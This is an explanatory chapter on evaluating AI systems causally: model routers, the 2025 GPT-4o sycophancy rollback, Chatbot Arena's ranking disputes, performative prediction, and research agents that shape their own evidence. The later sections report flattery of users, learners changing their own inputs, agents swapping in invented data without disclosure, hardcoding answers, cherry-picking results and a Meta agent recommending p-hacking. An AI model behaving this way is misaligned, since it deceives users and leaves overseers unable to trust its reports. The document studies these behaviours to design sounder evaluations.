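A router is software that sends each request to the model it predicts will do best. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes one that ChatGPT began using in August 2025. It chose between a fast model and a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The choice depended on the conversation's type and complexity, the tools needed, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals that included measured correctness, when users switched models, and how often they preferred a response.

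Suppose a router handles 6,000 easy requests and 4,000 hard ones. It sends 90% of the easy requests to a fast model and 90% of the hard ones to a stronger model. The table shows how often each model answers correctly.

| | Fast model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy requests | 90% of 5,400 | 95% of 600 |
| Hard requests | 50% of 400 | 70% of 3,600 |
| All requests it received | 87% of 5,800 | 74% of 4,200 |

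The stronger model is better at both kinds of request but scores 14 points lower overall. If each model answered all 10,000 requests, the stronger one would score 85% and the weaker one 74%. This is another Simpson's reversal, and it occurs even though the router is working as intended.

A router's logs are a worse starting point than an ad test because they contain no random assignment unless the company adds it. In an ad test, at least eligibility is random. Comparing the models on requests of equal difficulty would solve the problem in this example, but real labels are cruder. Among requests labeled "coding", the stronger model may still have received the harder ones.

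The company could instead assign 2% of requests by coin flip and compare the models on those alone. With a million requests in total, each model would get about 10,000 randomly assigned requests. The difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, small enough to detect the true 11-point gap easily.

The company can also replay stored requests through both models. This gives it both answers to the same request, but not the user's reaction to the answer they never saw. It can check the answers to a math problem, but for personal advice it needs a judge, and the comparison is then only as reliable as the judge.

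User reactions can also be a misleading signal for the router. Users who get a poor answer from the fast model may switch to the slower one, which is a useful sign that the router chose badly. They have less reason to switch after waiting a minute for a good answer to an easy question, so switching may reveal mistaken uses of the fast model more often than unnecessary uses of the slow one.

### Learning a router from old logs

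*Causal LLM Routing* (2025) studies how to train a new router on logs that contain only the chosen model's result. It aims to minimize regret, measured here as the average loss per request compared with always choosing the best model.

In the example, if we subtract 10 points from the stronger model's accuracy to account for the cost of using it, the fast model is better for easy requests (90 against 85) and the stronger model is better for hard ones (60 against 50). The old router sends a tenth of each kind to the wrong model, so its regret is 0.7 points. A new router that learned only from the overall scores would send everything to the fast model. Its regret would be 4 points, because it would lose 10 points on the 40% of requests that are hard.

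*Causal LLM Routing* corrects for the old router's choices when estimating how the other models would have done. A later overview, *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026), reports that such corrections can substantially improve routing. It lists difficulty, user group and the routing strategy itself as possible confounders. It also warns that when AI agents take many steps to finish a task, an early choice can affect the later steps. Similarly, if the fast model misunderstands the first question in a long chat, the stronger model may have to continue a confused conversation.

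Other researchers treat routing as a bandit problem, with each model as an option. *OrcaRouter* (2026) first trains a router on requests that every candidate model has answered. The company can then freeze the router or let it keep learning from live results. Freezing it makes a later A/B test easier to interpret because the product stays the same throughout, but a frozen router can't adapt when people start asking different questions.

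Feedback is also scarce, since most users never rate an answer. Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, derive upper limits on total regret when a router can get feedback on only a small number of requests. Leaving out slowly growing factors, the limits are:

- if feedback covers every model: d × T ÷ √m
- if feedback covers only the chosen model: d × T × √(K ÷ m)

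Here T is the number of requests, m is the feedback budget, K is the number of models, and d is the number of features that describe a request. Quadrupling the feedback budget halves either limit. With four models, a router that gets results only for the model it chooses needs four times the budget for the same guarantee.

*Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) uses predictions to fill in some of the missing scores for models the router didn't choose. This can speed up learning, but if the predictions come from logs in which the stronger model got the harder requests, they may repeat the bias in those logs.

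### What ChatGPT uses now

OpenAI has since removed most automatic routing from ChatGPT. On December 11, 2025, it ended automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports that the router had increased free users' use of reasoning models from less than 1% to 7% but reduced the number of daily users. It attributes the drop to people preferring faster answers to better ones.

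Comparing randomly chosen users with and without the router could support that conclusion. It would measure the combined effect of the models and the routing, which OpenAI needed to know to decide whether to keep the router. Comparing daily users before and after the launch would provide much weaker evidence, because rival chatbots were also changing.

Users on the paid Plus and Pro plans lost automatic switching on September 14, 2026, according to AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Models Explained*. They now choose how long the model thinks, from "Instant" to "Extra High", while free users can select "Think" for harder questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that automatic extra thinking remains as a setting for business customers.

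The logs still don't give a fair comparison when users choose for themselves. People will presumably choose more thinking for harder problems, so the slower settings can still look worse than they are. Usage limits also affect who gets which model. A subscriber who reaches the limit on thinking may continue with another model, so that model gets more requests from heavy users.

Routers remain common elsewhere. GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (June 2026) announced one that picks a model for programmers based on the complexity of the request and which models are available. Changes in availability could provide nearly random variation. If an outage sends ordinary requests to a different model for an hour, the company can compare that hour with similar ones. But if models become unavailable because demand is high, the requests may also differ from usual.

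### A balanced test with the wrong measure

Randomly assigning users to models avoids the router's problem, but it doesn't ensure the company measures the right thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that had looked good in an A/B test. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

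OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. After a model's initial training, OpenAI has it write answers, scores them using several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

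Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated evaluations, which generally looked good, and gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test. It judged such tests by thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. The results were favorable. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

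The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

This failure came from the measure, not from divergent delivery. Users tend to like agreeable answers, so thumbs ratings pushed the model toward agreement in training and then raised its score for agreeing in the test. An A/B test of a chatbot can assign each user a model at random and use that model for all their questions, so no auction decides which of them see it.

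Suppose 1,000 users in each arm ask for an opinion on a business plan, and 300 of the plans in each arm have a serious flaw. The old model points out 240 of the flaws, and the new model points out 60. Of the users who hear about a flaw, 50% give a thumbs-up. Of those who hear only praise, 80% do. The results are:

- Old model: 240 × 0.5 + 760 × 0.8 = 728 thumbs-up
- New model: 60 × 0.5 + 940 × 0.8 = 782 thumbs-up

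The new model wins on ratings by 5.4 percentage points, a statistically significant difference, although it misses 240 flaws instead of 60. The arms are perfectly balanced, and the test correctly measures the model's effect on ratings. A larger test wouldn't help, and neither would reweighting the users or recording allocation probabilities. The company would have to measure something other than ratings, such as how many flaws each model misses.

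The other two measures were not independent checks, because people may also prefer agreeable answers in side-by-side comparisons and return more often to a chatbot that praises them. All three measures could share a bias toward agreeable answers, so agreement among them would not show that they were right.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release on the basis of expert judgment or indirect measurements, even when A/B results look good. It planned an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users could try some models early. Those volunteers could notice problems that a thumbs rating misses, but they would not be typical users, so their reactions would be a poor estimate of everyone else's.

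In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT‑5 had cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. OpenAI also said that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction, so a company that judged the improvement only by satisfaction might reject it.

### How Chatbot Arena picks the models

Public leaderboards also rely on users' preferences. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which launched in 2023 and is now called Arena. In each "battle", a visitor enters a request, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one.

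The basic comparison is fairer than an A/B test of ads, because both models answer the same request from the same person. In an ordinary battle, the site chooses the models, so visitors can't send their harder requests to a favorite. But the models don't all appear equally often or face the same opponents.

Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors who have not all played each other. It gives each model a strength, π, and assumes that:

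chance that model A beats model B = π(A) ÷ (π(A) + π(B))

Arena converts the strengths to a points scale. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of battles, and a 50-point lead to about 57%, leaving out ties.

The rules for choosing models have changed. In May 2025, LMArena (now Arena) gave a model being tested a sampling weight of 5 until it had 3,000 votes, and a weight of 1 after its release. Models in the top ten had a weight of 3. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* described the probability of choosing each model as typically uniform, with adjustments such as more battles for new or leading models. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the uniform starting point and allows adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience. At least one model in every battle must be public, and at least 20%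 of battles must be between two public models.

A model may be good at coding and bad at Russian, in which case its score depends partly on which opponents and requests it happened to get. Extra battles can then shift the score as well as make it more precise, which wouldn't happen if one number described the model's strength against every opponent and on every request.

### The dispute over private variants

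*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about two million battles and 243 models, and argued that Arena's rules favored a few large companies. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard, so they had both an interest in the outcome and direct experience of the system.

The researchers found that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model at once and keep the scores private. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10. Meta also tested 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. They found no private tests by academic labs.

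A company that publishes only its best result benefits from luck. To show this, the researchers submitted two copies of the same Cohere model without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the difference was ordinary noise because the margins of error overlapped. But with margins of about 21 points either way, a company that picked the higher of two identical copies' scores would overstate its model's score by about 6 points on average.

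The two sides disagree more sharply about the effect of testing many variants. The original paper put the gain at about 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply, objected that the researchers had drawn scores from a bell curve instead of simulating votes, and that the result depended entirely on the width they chose for the curve. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A revised version of the paper simulates battles and gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, but a summary box still gives 100 points for 10.

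The figures of 11 and 50 differ mostly because the two sides simulated different things. In its reply, Arena simulated identical variants, so any gain came from luck alone. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. By a rough calculation that ignores ties, the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high, which is close to Arena's figure of 11.

Singh and colleagues simulated variants that differ in quality. For the best of 20 to score 50 points above average, the scores must have a standard deviation of about 27 points. If the variants differ that much, luck accounts for only about 3 of the 50 points, and voters' real preference for the chosen variant accounts for the rest. There is little evidence that variants differ this much. Two versions of another Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, but that is a single pair with wide margins of error.

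Arena argues that helping companies find their best model is good. It says it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any company could submit variants if there was capacity, and that it helped Cohere test nine models in 2025. But a company that tries 27 variants on Arena's voters can still pass a rival that submits one, even if the rival's models are better on average. Singh and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation. The published score may be accurate for the chosen variant but a poor guide to which company builds better models.

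"Better" here also means better liked by the people who vote. In April 2025, Arena said that the version of Llama 4 on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly downloadable version. Readers who had used the first score to judge the downloadable model had relied on a score for a different version.

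### Unequal sampling and retired models

Singh and colleagues also measured how often models appeared. A Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from Reka, a small company. Arena replied that it deliberately shows the best models more often to improve the site for visitors.

Some of the disagreement about sampling was over definitions. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and gave 40.9% for open models. The 8.8% covered only fully open-source models, while Arena's figure also included open-weight models, which people can download even if their developers don't share everything used to make them. The paper reports that 29.7% of the data went to open-weight models and 8.9% to fully open-source ones, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

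A company whose models appear in more battles gets a more precise score and more user requests to train on. The researchers trained three versions of a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, the versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons against a fixed rival. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data did not improve their general knowledge.

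The experiment shows that a model can learn something specific to Arena's kind of request from Arena data. It doesn't show how much the live scores would rise because, as Arena points out, an AI model rather than human voters judged the Arena-Hard answers. Also, 7.3% of requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month.

Retiring models causes a separate problem because the mix of requests changes over time. The researchers counted 205 models whose sampling rate had fallen nearly to zero without notice, compared with 47 on Arena's official list of retired models. Meanwhile, the share of requests in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but retired early would have answered few Russian requests, so its score would barely reflect that strength.

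Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task, one common early on and the other common later. Retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking of the remaining models, because its old results still counted toward their scores. More votes can't fix this if the retired model never gets the newer tasks, which is the lack of overlap described in the last section.

### What Arena changed

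Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, cap the number of private variants, retire open and closed models at equal rates, sample models more fairly, and list every retired model. Arena adopted some of this. It began a public list of retired models in June 2025, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records further changes:

- **July 2025:** Arena began giving battles less weight if they involved models that appeared often.
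- **September 2025:** It began marking a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until the model had enough new votes after its release.
- **May 2026:** It began counting votes from a new kind of battle, described below.

LMArena's *Arena-Rank* also made the ranking code public. But companies may still test several private variants, and Arena shares those results only with the company testing them.

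New votes shrink the error that luck adds to a selected variant's score. If the score was 11 points too high after 3,000 votes and Arena pools these with 2,000 new ones, the error falls to about 6.6 points. After 27,000 new votes, it is about 1 point. New votes don't remove the advantage of having had many variants to choose from.

The current policy says that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set", which is too strong. Reweighting can correct for a model being paired with certain opponents too often, though this widens the margins of error. It can't supply results for opponents a model was never paired with or requests it never received.

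Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its single-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. Arena noticed that the model on the left had an advantage, and so did models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies. Random selection did not prevent the second bias, because the chat already contained another model's answers. Arena now estimates both advantages and removes them from the scores, though this works less well if one company's models benefit more than another's.

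Even a sound method may not identify a clear winner, because the leading models are often too close to rank with confidence. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* finds that removing the most influential 0.003% of votes can change Arena's top model.

Arena has also used more than five million of its votes to train a router called Max. One version reached first place on Arena's overall leaderboard with a score of 1500. On fixed benchmarks, Max performed about as well as the leading models. The leaderboard result is good evidence that Max picks answers that Arena's voters like, but weaker evidence that the answers are more accurate, because the training and the test rewarded the same tastes, as they did in the GPT‑4o release.

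### Scores that count only some sessions

In June 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard for AI agents that scores what happens during real tasks instead of relying only on votes. One of its scores, Steerability, originally measured how often a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. This measure left out the occasions when the user didn't have to correct the model.

Suppose model A makes a mistake in 10% of its sessions and fixes half of those mistakes. Model B makes one in 40% of its sessions and fixes three-quarters. Model B scores higher on the original measure, the repair rate, by 75% to 50%. But model A leaves a mistake unfixed in only 5% of its sessions, against 10% for model B. Model A's lower repair rate may even result from it avoiding the easy mistakes, which leaves only hard ones to fix.

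Arena could assign sessions to the two models completely at random and still compare them incorrectly. The two groups of sessions start out alike, but each model's behavior then determines which sessions count, much as delivery does in an A/B test of ads. The solution is to count every session, as a lift test counts every user.

Arena adopted that approach on September 30, 2026, when it began scoring every turn it could judge, so that a model gets credit for being right the first time. Two weeks later it corrected a similar score for mistakes in running computer commands, because that score had counted only sessions where something went wrong. Many models' positions shifted.

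## AI systems that shape or select the evidence about themselves

In Arena's original agent scores, each model's behavior determined which of its sessions counted. More generally, an AI system can affect the evidence about itself in two ways. It can change the people who produce the data, as when a video app's suggestions change what its users like. It can also determine which data get collected or reported, as when an AI agent runs ten experiments and writes up one.

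### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. Developers usually look for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed population. Perdomo and colleagues instead judge each model on the population that results from using it:

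performative risk of a model = its average error on the data that arise while that model is in use

A model is *performatively stable* if, on the data that arise while it is in use, no other model would do better. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is measured for each model on the data that arise while that model is in use.

To see the difference, we can put numbers into an example from their paper. Suppose a video app predicts the chance that a gardener will watch a gardening video, and displays videos with higher predictions more prominently. Suppose also that 70% of gardeners watch when the app predicts 50%, and that each percentage point added to the prediction raises that share by 0.25 percentage points. The error is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 if the gardener watches and 0 if not.

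| Model | Prediction | Gardeners who watch | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

If an app predicts that 70% of gardeners will watch and 75% do, retraining raises the prediction to 75%. Then 76.25% watch, and after a few more rounds the prediction settles at 76.7%. At that point it matches the share of gardeners who watch, so further retraining doesn't change it.

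The optimal model's prediction is off by 10 points, but its average error is lower. It raises the share of gardeners who watch to 80%, which makes gardeners more alike and so easier to predict. This reduces the average error by more than the 10-point miss adds.

Old records would not show this. On data collected under the stable model, a prediction of 90% looks worse, with an error of 0.197 compared with the stable model's 0.179. A randomized test would compare the models correctly, as long as gardeners don't influence each other, because each model would affect its own users. But the app would then adopt a model that achieves a lower error by influencing people.

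Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the error measure is well behaved and people's behavior changes only mildly when the model does. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are close together, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that they can be far apart in general. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of algorithms that learn as data arrive converges to stability, however people respond. A continually learning system may therefore settle on a model that its own data support, even though a better one exists.

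To find the better model, a developer needs to know what data would have arisen under a different one. One approach is to estimate how people respond to each model and then use that estimate to search for the best one. *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (2022) attributes this approach to Miller and colleagues.

### When a learner gains by changing its inputs

If a company judges a recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks, the recommender can improve by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) treat the second kind of gain as a safety problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs "auto-induced distributional shift". Such a change can be good, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicted.

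An incentive to change users can exist without affecting what a learner does. For example, a recommender that learns only from the next click gets no feedback about the later benefit of changing someone's tastes. Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests to find out what would make a learner act on such an incentive.

In one test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero. Predicting zero for both is best in any single round. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round, which makes it trivial to predict. The program can therefore reduce its error in the next round by accepting a larger one now.

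The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers set the learner to maximize only the current reward, so it should defect.

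Ordinary learning algorithms almost always behaved as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, learners often cooperated or made the distorted prediction, although the measure of success was the same. Learners that happened to improve their own future conditions scored better, so the selection step copied them, without any of them having to plan ahead.

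In three of five runs, a standard method called Q-learning kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time without any selection step, so selection was not the only cause. When a learner usually repeats its moves, most of its rewards for cooperating come when it also cooperated on the previous move, so it can attribute a benefit of the previous move to the current one.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners among copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates then passes the benefit to the next learner, so it no longer looks better than its rivals. This reduced the unwanted behavior in both tests nearly to its level without selection, though in one setting learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

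Rotation did not work well in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation, where showing people an article increased their interest in its topic and people who disliked their recommendations used the service less. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. The researchers built these effects on users into the simulation, so it shows that selection can amplify them but doesn't measure how large they are on a real service.

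Performative prediction helps explain the result. In the gardening example, a model that only retrains stops at 76.7%, while a process that selects models by their long-run error would favor 90%. Methods that minimize performative risk directly therefore optimize for the gain that Krueger and colleagues want to keep hidden. Whether that is desirable depends on the change, since it is good to reduce errors by preventing crashes but usually not by narrowing people's interests.

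If a company repeatedly runs A/B tests on its recommenders for weeks at a time and keeps the winners, it will favor versions that make users easier to please or predict, even if each recommender optimizes only for the next click.

### Research agents that choose what to report

AI agents that carry out research can affect the evidence without changing anyone's behavior, by choosing which data and measure to use and which results to report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They had the systems work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of colored shapes, a task they invented so that neither system could have seen the answers in its training data.

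In the first experiment, each system had to choose four of 20 datasets, which varied in difficulty and were listed in random order under meaningless names. Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across five levels of difficulty when given only the names. When it was also given the best known score on each dataset, the share of its choices from the easiest level rose from 18% to 47%. Choosing easier datasets could make a method look better than it is, but it isn't clearly self-serving, since a high existing score is also harder to beat.

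To detect cheating with test data, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a legitimate method should score no more than about 80% or 70%, respectively. Neither The AI Scientist v2 nor Agent Laboratory trained on the test data in any of its 20 runs. But The AI Scientist v2 replaced the data with a smaller or invented dataset in five runs and scored 97% to 100% in four of them. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs. Some of the resulting papers did not mention the substitution.

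A third experiment gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy and included errors that lowered the score on one of them. Neither system systematically picked the measure with the better score. When the instructions listed one particular measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all 20 runs, including the 10 in which that measure gave the worse result. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both, but sometimes substituted measures of its own.

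The clearest problem arose when the systems chose among finished experiments. Each system automatically scores its experiments to decide which to develop or report. Luo and colleagues gave this step five experiments ranked from best to worst, then swapped the test results so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. (Developers use validation data to choose among methods and should save test data for a final check.) The table shows how often each system chose the best- and worst-ranked experiments in 200 trials per condition.

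| Training and validation rank | Agent Laboratory, before swap | Agent Laboratory, after swap | AI Scientist v2, before swap | AI Scientist v2, after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| Worst | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

A system that ignored test results would have chosen the same experiments before and after the swap. Both systems used test results to choose their experiments, so the score they report is partly due to the winner's luck.

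Reading the finished papers hardly helps to catch such problems. When Luo and colleagues had a language model look for all four, it was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Even then, it raised a false alarm for 30% of sound projects. If 100 of 1,000 projects had a given flaw, the model would correctly flag about 78 and wrongly flag about 270.

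### What newer agents do

Those systems used models that are now old. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each had three attempts to write a program that identifies Quran verses from error-filled transcripts of recitations. The agents worked alone for up to an hour, keeping each change that improved a score they could see.

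Codex's average error score was about a tenth of Claude Code's, largely because it had written answers into its programs. Its three programs contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers each, while Claude Code's contained none. The agents were scored on the same 258 recordings they were working on, and the error report included the correct verses. The instructions didn't prohibit using them.

The researchers then set aside 107 recordings, told both agents about this, removed the answers from the error report and isolated each run. The memorizing stopped, and on the held-out recordings Codex identified and separated verses better, with an error of 0.085 against the other agent's 0.121. An agent that exploits a weak test may therefore still produce the better method under a stronger one. Three runs per agent on one task are too few to show much about how either agent behaves in general.

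A score shown to AI agents can also be misleading when the agents have no access to the correct answers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The agents sent their predictions to an outside server, which returned a score. On the main task, they closed 97% of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. The best method tuned by two of the researchers closed 23%.

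But the agents also found shortcuts. On math problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On coding problems, they grouped solutions by the AI model that wrote them and worked out which groups were usually right. They also tried different random seeds, the numbers that set a program's random choices, and kept the ones that scored well. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, the improvement was within the margin of error.

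Not every agent inflates its results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers and asked those papers' authors to review the results. They found no significant misrepresentation of experiments or data. The agents abandoned their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them, and an automated reviewer in their setup never recommended acceptance. The human reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, partly because the agents had drawn broad negative conclusions from a few weak tests. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their outside AI reviewers, which is a mild form of selective reporting.

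*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes another agent that corrected for a misleading score. During an automated training run, the agent detected that its internal score kept reaching new highs while results on an external test did not improve, and it began treating a high internal score as a warning sign. It could do this only because it had an external result to compare the score with.

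### How far the comparison with advertising goes

A delivery algorithm or a research agent can produce misleading results without any intent to deceive. The delivery algorithm selects people who are likely to respond, and Agent Laboratory apparently took the datasets at the top of the list. But a research agent can control more of the experiment than a delivery algorithm can.

| Decision | A/B test of ads | Research by an AI agent |
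|---|---|---|
| Which cases produce data | Delivery algorithm, within randomly assigned arms | Often the agent |
| What counts as success | Advertiser | Sometimes the agent |
| How to calculate the result | Platform's fixed code | Often the agent |
| Which results to report | Platform reports every arm | Often the agent |

An agent's research is in one way easier to check than an ad experiment, because an evaluator can often rerun the finished program on new data, while an advertiser can't repeat an ad's first showing to the same people.

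AI agents now also help analyze A/B tests. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes one used by Meta's staff. Fixed code calculates every number in the agent's reports, but the agent chooses which analyses to run. In some sessions it recommended p-hacking, which means searching through analyses until one looks significant. For example, it suggested leaving out days with unfavorable results. Some employees asked for p-hacking directly, for instance by asking whether any seven-day period was significant.

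Such an analysis can mislead even when all its numbers are correct. If a change has no effect and someone checks 20 unrelated measures, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual threshold. An analyst's limited time used to discourage such searches, but an agent removes that limit.

An agent could also combine both kinds of control. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for the Chinese video company Kuaishou. Daley and colleagues describe such an agent as generating changes and refining them using live test results. If it also chose which results to report, it could influence both the users and the evidence about them.

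### Randomization held by the evaluator

If the evaluator assigns cases at random, the system can't pick the ones on which it will do well. An evaluator who wants to test a method on four of 20 datasets can choose them at random, which would have prevented The AI Scientist v2 from favoring easy ones. The evaluator must also count every assigned case, or the system's behavior may again determine which cases affect the result.

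The main drawback is that some people get the worse system during the test. If users influence each other, the evaluator may need to randomize whole groups, as in the test that assigned countries. Four randomly chosen datasets may also be unusually easy, so using all 20 is better when computing time allows.

Randomization doesn't stop a system from changing people. In the gardening example, a randomized experiment would correctly show that the 90% model has the lowest error. The evaluator would still have to decide whether the model's low error is a good reason to use it.

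### Recorded allocation probabilities

Sometimes the system has to help choose the cases for human review. Suppose a company uses an AI agent for 10,000 jobs and lets software based on the same model select some for people to review. Of these jobs, 9,000 are routine, with faults in 1%, and 1,000 are risky, with faults in 20%. The software has a 10% chance of selecting each routine job and a 2% chance of selecting each risky one.

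Reviewers would then see about 900 routine jobs with nine faults and 20 risky jobs with four faults. The fault rate among reviewed jobs would be 1.4%, about half the true rate of 2.9%. Dividing the number of faults found in each type of job by the probability that a job of that type is selected gives 9 ÷ 0.1 + 4 ÷ 0.02 = 290, the true number of faults.

Here too, weighting adds noise. If reviewers happened to find five faults in the risky jobs instead of four, the estimated rate would rise from 2.9% to 3.4%. The company can reduce this noise by setting a higher minimum probability, which means paying for more reviews. Separate software should make the random draws and record the probabilities, because the correction fails if the system under review misreports them.

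### A frozen version

As with a router, freezing a system makes a test easier to interpret but prevents the system from adapting. In the gardening example, a model frozen at 70% keeps an error of 0.190, while one that retrains reaches 0.179. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes the same tradeoff. A developer who never deploys an update avoids causing further shifts in the data but gives up the chance of reaching a stable model.

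Evaluators have to freeze more than the model, because a system whose memory can change still changes between runs. In Askarbekuly and colleagues' experiments, Claude Code twice saved unrequested notes for "future runs" in its long-term memory, and a Codex run read another agent's unfinished solution through a shared code history. The researchers discarded the affected runs of their second study and gave each new run a fresh copy of the project.

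### Separate training data

Memorized answers don't help an agent on data it has never seen, so testing on such data can reveal memorization. Recommenders can be tested on new users in a similar way. If a recommender became more accurate by changing its users' tastes over several months, that gain should shrink among people who have never used it.

Setting data aside for testing leaves less for training, but a small test set gives noisy results. Askarbekuly and colleagues had only two recordings in their test set that were not Quran recitation. One Codex run misclassified one of them, and that mistake accounted for the whole difference between the two agents' average total scores.

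Test data also lose their value when an agent gets repeated scores on them. Suppose an agent answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions by flipping coins, submits 1,000 sets of answers this way, and keeps the best. That set will score about 55%, even though the agent has learned nothing. Wen and colleagues found that only very strict caps on submissions, such as about 10 over hundreds of hours of work, suppressed their agents' tricks.

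*MAGNET* (2026) describes another automated research system, which uses the same data to find errors, choose models and decide when to stop. The paper acknowledges the risk this creates and recommends keeping a separate test set for the final report.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce problems such as deception in small language models. The agents saw their scores on some benchmarks but never on a hidden one. The researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to examine further, so they made the final check with simulated conversations that had played no part in that choice.

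The best methods still improved on the original models in almost every case. But the researchers acknowledged that the agents' best visible score, which they compared with human proposals, was too high because it was the best of about 150.

### Outcomes measured outside the system

An agent cannot alter or miscalculate a score that an independent evaluator computes. Meta's analysis agent uses fixed code for this, while Wen et al. and Chen et al. used separate evaluators. Meta's experience also shows that, even with this safeguard, an agent can still choose which correct numbers to look at.

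The outside measure must also match the goal. Wen and colleagues' server scored the math answers correctly, but the agents had found a way to get them right without solving the intended problem. Subject experts can catch more of these shortcuts, but they are slow and expensive. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each needed days of expert review. The reviewers may also have been biased, because they had worked on the same questions themselves and knew that an AI had written the papers.

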